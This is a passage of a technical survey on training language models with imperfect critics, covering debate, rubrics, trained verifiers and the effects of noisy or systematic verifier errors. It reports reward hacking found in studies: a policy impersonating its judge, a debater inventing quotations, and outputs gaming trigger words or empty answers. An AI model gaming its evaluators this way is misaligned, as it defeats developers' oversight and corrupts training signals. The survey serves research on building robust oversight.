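*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second could agree or object, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Across five pairings of debaters and judges, debate clearly improved the verdicts in three and had no effect in two. In the three successful pairings, the objecting model was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the objecting model was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead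 of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can measure whether both conditions hold before they rely on debate.

Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the first objection, and further speeches made no measurable difference.

All these studies tested debate without training the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) trained them with reinforcement learning. One model played two roles. As Alice it solved competition-style mathematics problems, and as Bob it argued that Alice's solution was wrong. A weaker model, which never changed during training, read the solution and the argument and voted eight times. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, $r$, and Bob's was $1 - r$. Kenton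 and colleagues had an answer key but, except in one comparison run, used it only to measure the results.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The judge solved 66.7% of these problems, so the policy outperformed its critic even without debate. Debate closed about 45% of the remaining gap to the answer key.

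Debate's larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak. When the judge worked alone, Alice learned to insert commentary impersonating the judge, and did so in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, these tricks did not appear and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. This would matter most on tasks with no answer key, where a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

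However, Bob also learned ways to trick the judge. In early runs with no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long objections that impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to 150 words or fewer, which also makes it harder for him to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, so rebuttals may help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

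Debate gives the judge better evidence, but the judge still decides the verdict. Kenton and colleagues also tried using the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

Long arguments cause a different problem. The ten-round search above works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains the mistake. A model may have good reason to think a conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. If it disputes one of 1,000 plausible steps at random, it will almost always pick a sound one and lose. Theorists call arguments with such hard-to-find errors obfuscated arguments. They have proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy, in which the second model estimates how likely each step is to be true and no longer has to name the false one. The experiments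 above used short speeches or contest-style problems, so they provide little evidence on whether debate can handle obfuscated arguments.

### Splitting a judgement into a rubric

Instead of helping the judge with arguments, a developer can ask it easier questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include telling the user to call an ambulance and asking about other symptoms. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. A simple version is

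$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if output $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last criteria scores 0.7.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and compared them with models trained on a judge's direct rating of the whole answer. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% improvement would raise a score of 30 to about 39. HealthBench uses rubrics, which probably favours a model trained on them, so the smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is better evidence of improved knowledge or reasoning.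 Rubrics also made small judges more useful and narrowed the gap between small and large ones.

A rubric can also help identify which part of an output caused a failure, whereas standard GRPO treats every token in an output alike. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train a model that writes interactive web applications. Its judging system traced each failed requirement to the code probably responsible, and the tokens in that code received three times the normal weight when the output had a negative advantage. Applications that would not run received a reward of at most 0.1. Working ones received more than 0.2, with the amount depending on how many requirements they met and how serious the failures were. The model's pass rate on MiniAppBench rose by 14.4 points to 41.25%.

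A rubric's trustworthiness comes from the knowledge of whoever writes its criteria. Jin and colleagues relied on human expertise, with a language model helping to draft the rubrics. Rubrics make each judgement narrower, but the policy gets no reward for qualities the rubric omits, and the criteria may be weighted wrongly even if each one is judged correctly.

### A critic trained to find the likeliest failure

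Some tasks have too many criteria to list. A program has to work on every possible input, and a long biography may contain dozens of factual claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking everything by training a second model to guess where an output is most likely to fail. An outside validator then tests only that point.

The method rests on a simple identity. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if output $y$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if it meets every criterion in the set $C(x)$, and

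$$\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c) = \min_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c).$$

Because a single failed criterion makes the reward zero, a fault-finder that named a failed criterion whenever one existed would give exactly the same reward as checking the whole list. In training, the fault-finder earns a reward when the validator confirms the failure it named, and the policy earns one when the validator does not.

For biographies, the validator compared the named claim with Wikipedia. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9% of the facts were correct. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The model trained with the fault-finder also stated slightly fewer correct facts per biography, so part of the difference came from caution.

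Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using a model half the size.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fault-finder stays fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Fault-finder learns too | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, training left the policy slightly worse than before, so the improvement depended on the validator. Training with the fixed fault-finder gave the highest share of correct facts, but only because the policy learned to make fewer claims. When the fault-finder kept learning, the policy produced more correct facts and fewer wrong ones.

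The same thing happened with code. Over three rounds, the share of test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% for a fixed fault-finder but stayed above 39% for one that kept learning. The final scores on a standard programming test differed less, at 93.3% with the learning fault-finder and 92.1% with the fixed one.

These results directly support the view that critics can keep up with a policy, but the approach works only where a validator can settle each dispute. *RLAC* reduces the number of checks a developer needs without changing which claims can be checked. A validator can check a date of birth against Wikipedia, but no comparable source can confirm that a research direction is unpromising.

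### Training a model to verify

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train the verifier. Whether a solution is correct is a true-or-false question, so for problems with an answer key, the developer can score the verifier's judgments as easily as the solver's answers.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) collected 16 solutions to each of many competition mathematics problems and used the answer key to label them right or wrong. A reasoning model then judged each solution step by step and received a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. They dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because the model could have learned to guess from a problem's difficulty without finding the mistake.

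Training raised the verifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5% on solutions to the 2024 AIME contest. Taking a majority vote over 64 verdicts raised it to about 97.5%, where it levelled off. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining failures to biases in the model that further sampling cannot remove. Even on a problem that the solver got right two thirds of the time, the verifier misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions.

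To choose among many solutions, the researchers combined the verdicts with a penalty for rare answers:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \left( \bar r(a) - \lambda\,\frac{\ln (NM)}{N_a M + 1} \right),$$

where $N$ is the number of solutions, $M$ the number of verdicts on each, $N_a$ the number of solutions that reach answer $a$, $\bar r(a)$ the average verdict on them, and $\lambda$ a constant. Take $\lambda = 1$ with 16 solutions and 16 verdicts on each. An answer that appears once and gets perfect verdicts scores 0.67, and one that appears ten times with an average verdict of 0.9 scores 0.87, so the method picks the second. On the 2025 contest, this took a solver from 54% to 70% with 16 times the computing, and to 83% with more. Shi and Jin did not train the solver against the verifier, so these figures don't show how the verifier would perform against a policy learning to exploit it.

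The verifier trained only on questions with a final answer, and its reliable signal came entirely from answer keys. Its skill still seems to extend to written proofs, since human experts found that it caught most of the problems in difficult ones.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applies reinforcement learning to written proofs. Human experts first scored a set of proofs, and a verifier learned to predict those scores. A second check tested whether the flaws it reported were real. The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs, which also had to assess its own work honestly. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each one and used the combined verdicts as new training labels. This extends human judgement to proofs that no expert has scored. But combining verdicts removes only random errors, so if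 the verifier consistently overlooks a flaw, proofs with that flaw will be wrongly labelled and used in its next round of training.

### Learning from reference answers

Many fields have good answers on record, but a simple program cannot tell whether a model's answer means the same thing in different words. An examiner knows that "the heart can't pump enough blood" and "cardiac output is inadequate" are equivalent, but a rule that compares text treats them as different answers.

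In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter language model to compare outputs with reference answers. This judge returns the probability that the two agree. A policy of the same size, trained on that reward, outperformed a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters by 8.6%. With rule-based matching, performance could get worse as the researchers added more free-form training data.

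Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, remove the judge altogether. Suppose a policy writes some reasoning $z$ and then an answer $y$, and earns 1 only if $y$ is exactly the reference answer $y^*$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big].$$

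The right-hand side is the average probability that the policy gives the reference answer after its own reasoning. A developer can compute that probability directly and reward reasoning that raises it. This requires no verifier, so the policy cannot earn reward by exploiting a verifier's mistakes. In tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, the method matched or beat training with a model as verifier.

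Both methods depend on whoever wrote the references. Zhou and colleagues' formula also gives no direct credit for a correct answer worded differently from the reference, so it suits short answers better than essays or research plans, where two excellent outputs may have almost nothing in common.

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to create a known answer for tasks that lack one. Several copies of a model summarise a document, but one of them, the "spy", receives a version with important passages missing. All the copies then read the summaries and vote on which one came from the spy. The training program chose the spy, so it can score each vote exactly. Copies also receive a higher reward for writing when their summaries attract fewer votes. The trained 8-billion-parameter model won 75% of comparisons on summaries and 77% on creative writing. However, only the reward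 for voting is checked against a known answer. The reward for writing depends on the other copies' votes, so a copy could avoid votes with a summary that sounds complete but isn't.

### When critic and policy share mistakes

Most of these methods use critics that closely resemble the policy. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, one model played both debaters using two prompts, and the judge had a similar design and training data. Trębacz describes how OpenAI uses the same Codex model to write and review code. A misunderstanding that leads a policy to make a mistake may also lead its critic to approve the mistake.

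Suppose a policy is wrong on 20% of problems. A critic that misses one mistake in ten, at random, lets wrong answers through on 2% of problems. Three such critics, each with a veto and each making independent errors, let through only 0.02%. Now suppose half the policy's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that every critic shares, so no critic catches them. One critic then lets through 11%, and three let through just over 10%.

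Models do share errors on roughly this scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that switching to a different network architecture may not help much. Rubrics don't remove the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of judging model tended to be wrong on the same items. More capable versions of the judges made correlated errors too.

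One reply is that a critic can share a policy's weaknesses and still help. Kenton and colleagues' debaters shared all their parameters, but arguing against one of the debaters, Alice, gave the model an incentive to look for errors that it lacked when arguing as Alice. In preliminary runs, a separate critic that did not learn gave no improvement over the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make it normal for critics and policies to be similar.

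Another reply is to use several different judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work in which a jury of small models from different families outperformed one large judge. Disagreement among judges can expose an error that only some of them make, but not a bias toward an irrelevant feature that they all share. Combining judgments may help humans more than models. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting after a debate raised human accuracy from 46% to 65%, while no way of combining model judges produced a significant improvement.

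Developers can also look for contradictions. If two judges both accept that Ann is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Ann, they share at least one error, and developers can tell without knowing either person's age. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts such cases to get a minimum estimate of shared error without labels. This method misses false beliefs that are consistent with everything else the judges accept.

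Finding those errors requires evidence from outside the models, such as an answer key, a test or a planted mistake. A developer can insert a flaw into otherwise good work, check whether every critic overlooks it, and train the critics on the flaws they missed. But McAleese and colleagues note that the bugs people insert differ considerably from the ones models make naturally. People can also only plant mistakes they know how to recognise.

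## Does an imperfect critic slow learning or cap it?

Every critic described so far makes mistakes, except the rules of a game and a working proof checker. Some mistakes only delay the policy's progress, while others stop or reverse it, depending mainly on whether the policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger them. The argument that mistakes only delay learning comes from *Rate or Fate?*, in which Rad and colleagues asked whether a verifier's errors also change where learning ends up.

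### An equation for learning from a faulty verifier

Rad and colleagues base their analysis on Youden's index $J$, a verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) minus its false-positive rate (FPR). It is 1 for a perfect verifier and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

Take one question, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. A single parameter $z$ controls this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Correct answers score $J$ more than wrong ones on average. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation $s$, so the average advantage of correct answers is higher by $J/s$. Wrong answers make up a share $p$ of the sample, and each moves $z$ by its advantage times $1-p$. Correct answers make up the other $1-p$, and each moves $z$ by its advantage times $-p$. The total push on $z$ is therefore proportional to $-p(1-p)J/s$. A small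 change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2, \qquad s(p) = \sqrt{a(1-a)}, \qquad a = \text{TPR} - J\,p,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a$ is the share of answers the verifier accepts.

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the share of wrong answers grows or shrinks. If $J$ is above zero, the share shrinks towards zero even with a poor verifier, and the verifier's errors affect only the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is exactly zero, the share drifts at random, and if $J$ is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate.

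Learning speed also depends on how often the policy already answers a question correctly. Even with a perfect verifier, accuracy initially improves about 127 times more slowly on a question the policy gets right one time in a hundred than on one it gets right half the time.

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the pass-or-fail results of the problems' tests as correct, then randomly flipped them at chosen rates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

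| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the prediction in every row, and the model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. However, the runs lasted only two passes through the data, and every noisy run ended below the clean one. They show that learning continues at $J = 0.3$, but not that it would eventually reach the clean run's level.

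The equation also leaves out the KL penalty. When Rad and colleagues add one, training settles where the push from the verifier balances the penalty's pull back towards the starting policy. Even random errors then lower the final level, because they reduce $J$, which weakens the push and leaves the policy closer to where it started.

### When the policy changes the error rate

The equation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. A toy model shows how much this assumption matters. As in the earlier example of self-training, each new policy reproduces exactly the mix of answers the verifier accepted. The policy starts with 1% correct answers, and the verifier accepts a random 95% of correct answers and a random 5% of wrong ones. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 19, so accuracy goes from 1% to 16%, then 79%, then 99%.

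Now suppose 0.1% of the starting outputs are wrong answers that the verifier always accepts. If it also accepts every correct answer, the ratio of correct answers to these wrong ones stays at ten to one, and accuracy levels off at 91%. If it accepts only 95% of correct answers, that ratio shrinks by 5% each round.

| Round | Correct answers | Always-accepted wrong answers | $J$ on current outputs |
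|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 15.8% | 1.7% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 72.2% | 8.0% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 88.4% | 10.3% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 89.0% | 10.9% | −0.04 |
| 20 | 78.2% | 21.8% | −0.05 |
| 45 | 49.9% | 50.1% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 94.4% | −0.05 |

The verifier's rules do not change during training. $J$ falls because training removes the wrong answers that the verifier can catch, until almost all the remaining wrong answers are the kind it always accepts. In each round, the sign of $J$ still correctly predicts whether accuracy will rise or fall next, but its starting value does not predict the final accuracy. A developer who tested this verifier before training would measure a false-positive rate of 5.1% instead of 5.0%, and would have little reason to worry.

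In this model, the kind of output with the highest acceptance rate always takes over eventually. The verifier rejects 5% of correct answers in both versions. This did no lasting harm in the first, but in the second it gives the special wrong answers a small advantage that builds up over many rounds until they take over. Stopping at round 4 would avoid most of the damage. The rise and fall resembles the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models.

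Real verifiers can also get worse as their inputs change. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a model that judged answers without a reference answer. As the models producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%. That comparison did not involve training, so it supports the general concern more than the toy model's exact mechanism.

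### Random and systematic errors tested side by side

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether an imperfect critic slows learning or caps it. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can score every answer exactly, and deliberately added errors to the scores. The errors were random in some runs and systematic in others, where they depended on features such as the answer's format or a certain word. After training, accuracy on 500 new problems was as follows:

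| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
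| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points, although randomly rejecting half of the correct answers left OLMo 13.5 points behind at the end of training. Systematically rejecting correct answers did little damage because the policy learned to avoid the format that triggered the rejections. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more harm, and two rules that look equally silly had very different effects.

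With "Certainly", the policy learned to open its answers with that word but otherwise kept its working, which was mostly sound. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all the answers in a group earned the same reward and learning stopped. With "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call the conditional advantage of a pattern. Let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain pattern $t$, and let $A^*_i$ be the advantage that output $i$ would have earned from an exact verifier. Then

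$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i.$$

A positive value means outputs with the pattern are better than average. To test this, they trained a model for each of 51 three-word phrases, using a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
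| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to appear in correct answers become more common as those answers do, even if the phrases start out fairly rare, and accuracy then stalls. A common phrase that tends to appear in bad answers takes over the output and ruins the policy, as in the last row, where the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. If such a phrase is rarer at the start, it tends to die out, because rewarding correct answers makes the policy less likely to write it. The toy model leaves out this effect because it treats kinds of output as independent, but in a neural network, reinforcing one output also changes the probability of others.

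The toy model's rule about acceptance rates does match another of their results. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not use the loophole and learned almost normally. Correct answers always earned a reward in these runs, so the loophole was a less reliable way to earn a reward than answering correctly.

The number of errors a verifier made was a poor predictor of how much it harmed learning. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that tolerated small errors in either direction and made it tolerate them in only one. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but produced a worse policy, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant rejecting nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned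 to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic. However, if a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the policy cannot avoid rejection by changing how it answers, so it learns nothing about that topic.

These are small models doing one artificial task, although a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Loopholes that nobody planted can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run against a language-model judge that gave too much credit to phrases that usually introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study they cover, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

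### Can more computing make up for the errors?

If random errors only slow learning, a developer could use a cheap, unreliable verifier and train for longer. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. It reached 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed just 30%, although the equation predicts only slower progress at that error rate, where $J$ is 0.4.

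*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, directly tested whether more computing can make up for errors in the critic's verdicts. It trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, added random errors to the verdicts, and increased the number of attempts per question. The models still did worse than those trained without the added errors, and each increase in computing helped much less than the one before.

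This is good evidence that developers cannot easily make up for a bad verifier by sampling more attempts per question, but it does not refute Rad and colleagues' equation, which does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make each update less noisy, but the average update still depends on $J$. The equation predicts that the gap closes with more training steps, and varying the number of attempts mostly does not test that prediction. Gupta and Joshi also report that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in runs with a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about six points in a short test, so part of the loss came from the training settings.

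### Precision, recall and the cost of each error

Developers often have to choose between a strict verifier and a lenient one. A strict verifier has high precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and low recall (the true-positive rate).

In the toy model, each round's precision becomes the policy's accuracy in the next round. The first round's precision was only 16%, but the policy had been right just 1% of the time, so its accuracy still improved greatly. Low precision alone does not prevent learning, because precision exceeds the policy's current accuracy whenever $J$ is above zero.

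Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, are sometimes cited for the advice to put precision first. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python exercises, using a language model as a judge to predict whether each test would pass instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.87, close to the 0.90 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 and then declined, while the score the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision.

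Plesner and colleagues now write that their data do not establish that precision matters more. They ran each judge once and measured it on the outputs of the policy it was used to train. When a policy gets worse, its judge's precision falls because there are fewer correct answers to accept. Low precision may therefore have been partly a result of the bad training.

They also varied the two error rates separately, but the design could not have shown whether one kind of error was more harmful than the other. For each group of attempts, one random decision determined whether all passes became fails, and another determined whether all fails became passes. If only one change applied, every attempt got the same score and the policy learned nothing from that group. If both applied, good and bad attempts swapped scores. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of any of these outcomes.

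Their work does show that the pattern of random errors affects training. Reversing the results of whole groups lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.890 with clean training to 0.884 with 20% of groups reversed. A reversed group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but the remaining groups outweigh it. At a rate of 10%, reversing individual attempts did more damage than reversing whole groups, probably because it changes which attempts in a group look best.

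Direct comparisons of false positives and false negatives give conflicting results. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives did more harm at the same $J$. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, false negatives lowered accuracy faster. The learning equation may explain the difference. Two verifiers with the same $J$ and opposite errors differ only in $s$, the spread of the scores, and a smaller spread means faster learning. When the policy is usually wrong, a strict verifier accepts very few answers, so the spread is small and each accepted answer counts for more. When the policy is usually right, a lenient verifier has the smaller spread. The spreads are equal when the policy is right exactly half the time.

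Rad and colleagues' models solved at most about a fifth of their problems, and at that success rate false positives should do more harm than false negatives. Models practising grade-school mathematics may well be right more than half the time, in which case false negatives should do more harm and the two findings are compatible. This reasoning applies to random errors. When the errors are systematic, false positives are usually the greater danger because only they can reward the policy for bad work.

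### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, simple algebra can undo the average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key contains 1/3. With a false-positive rate FPR, a wrong answer earns FPR on average and a correct one earns FPR $+\,J$. Subtracting FPR from each score $r$ and dividing by $J$ therefore gives

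$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J},$$

which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. For a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted answer now earns 1.125 and a rejected one earns −0.125.

Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies random fluctuations, tenfold if $J$ is 0.1. GRPO's rescaling of the scores within each group would also cancel the correction, so the developer has to apply it after the rescaling. The researchers' other method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers.

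Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the forward correction raised a benchmark score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* takes a similar approach. It estimates how often a reward model is wrong, and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

Neither correction can stop the policy from exploiting systematic errors, because both adjust a score according to the verdict alone. A wrong answer that the verifier always accepts receives the same corrected score as an accepted correct answer. The corrections do recover some of the learning speed lost to random errors.

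### Mistakes in the answer key

Sometimes the verifier works but the answer key is wrong for a question. The verifier then rejects every correct answer and rewards one particular mistake, so training teaches the policy that mistake. $J$ is below zero for that question, even if it is high on average over the whole set.

Several studies had suggested that a critic's errors hardly matter. In the best known, a Qwen model trained only on supposedly wrong answers came within five points of the accuracy of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined that data and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. In some cases, the original answer key listed only one of several valid answers. In others, the checking program failed to recognise the listed answer when it was written in another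 form.

Zhu and Kang removed those answers, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. A model trained on them scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics contest problems than a model trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The loss was smaller when fewer keys were wrong, starting at 1.5 points with 10% wrong. The forward correction did not help, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates.

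The wrong answer keys came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so it already tended to give those answers. Because the verifier rewarded them, the model's average reward in training was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys.

Accidental human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and found that 372 contained mistakes. They corrected these and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions separately. Training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

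### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward ignores the answer, so it has $J = 0$ and should have taught the model nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME contest.

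Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can go, favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen's mathematics model already tends to reason in a code-like style, which works well on these problems.

Another possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test. When researchers showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 55% of them, while a Llama model could complete 4%. On problems that the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. A third possibility is that any sufficiently strong model can benefit, and that clipping is too weak to explain the gains. Some models outside the Qwen family also improved, which supports this account.

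Whatever the cause, a rising score does not prove that a policy learned from its critic. This weakens much of the evidence that training works despite errors, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues' 40% result, for example, comes from a Qwen model tested on MATH-500, and errors harmed their Llama model much more. A convincing experiment needs a comparison run with random rewards, more than one family of models, and test problems newer than the models.

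The main experiments here meet these standards to different degrees. Rad and colleagues' run at $J = 0$ is such a comparison. It gained only 0.6 points, so the larger gains at higher $J$ probably came from the verdicts, but they used only one model. Egashira and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and used two model families. Zhu and Kang used Qwen2.5-Math-7B for their mathematics runs, but they included contests held after its release and used other models as well in their database experiment.

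### Which errors set a limit

A critic's errors cap learning when the policy can find a kind of wrong output that earns at least as much reward as correct work. Accuracy stalls if the two earn the same reward, and falls if the wrong output earns more or displaces good habits as it becomes more common. A wrong answer key also caps learning on the questions it covers. Random errors, and rejections that the policy can avoid by changing its format, mainly slow learning as long as $J$ stays above zero. Slower learning can still lower the final score, because developers have limited budgets and may use a KL penalty.

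Measuring a critic is therefore most useful during training, on the current policy's outputs. This requires at least occasional access to a better judge, which can also repair some of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier for one training step in ten, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct work.

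A cheaper remedy is to require approval from a second critic. Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project at Stanford, give a formula for how much this helps. If the verifier accepts a share $u$ of wrong answers, the second critic accepts a share $v$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly their errors coincide, the share that passes both is

$$\rho\,u + (1-\rho)\,u\,v.$$

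With $u = 5\%$ and $v = 10\%$, the pair lets through 0.5% of wrong answers if the critics are independent and 2.75% if $\rho$ is 0.5. The second critic can close a loophole without being very accurate overall. In the toy model, it could accept 90% of correct answers and half of the special wrong ones. The pair would then accept 85.5% of correct answers and 50% of the special wrong ones, so training would favor correct answers.

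Developers can also train a critic on the loopholes that policies find. Gupta and Joshi describe training judges to reject the meaningless outputs they had previously accepted. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found other outputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

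## Do exact checks measure what people want?

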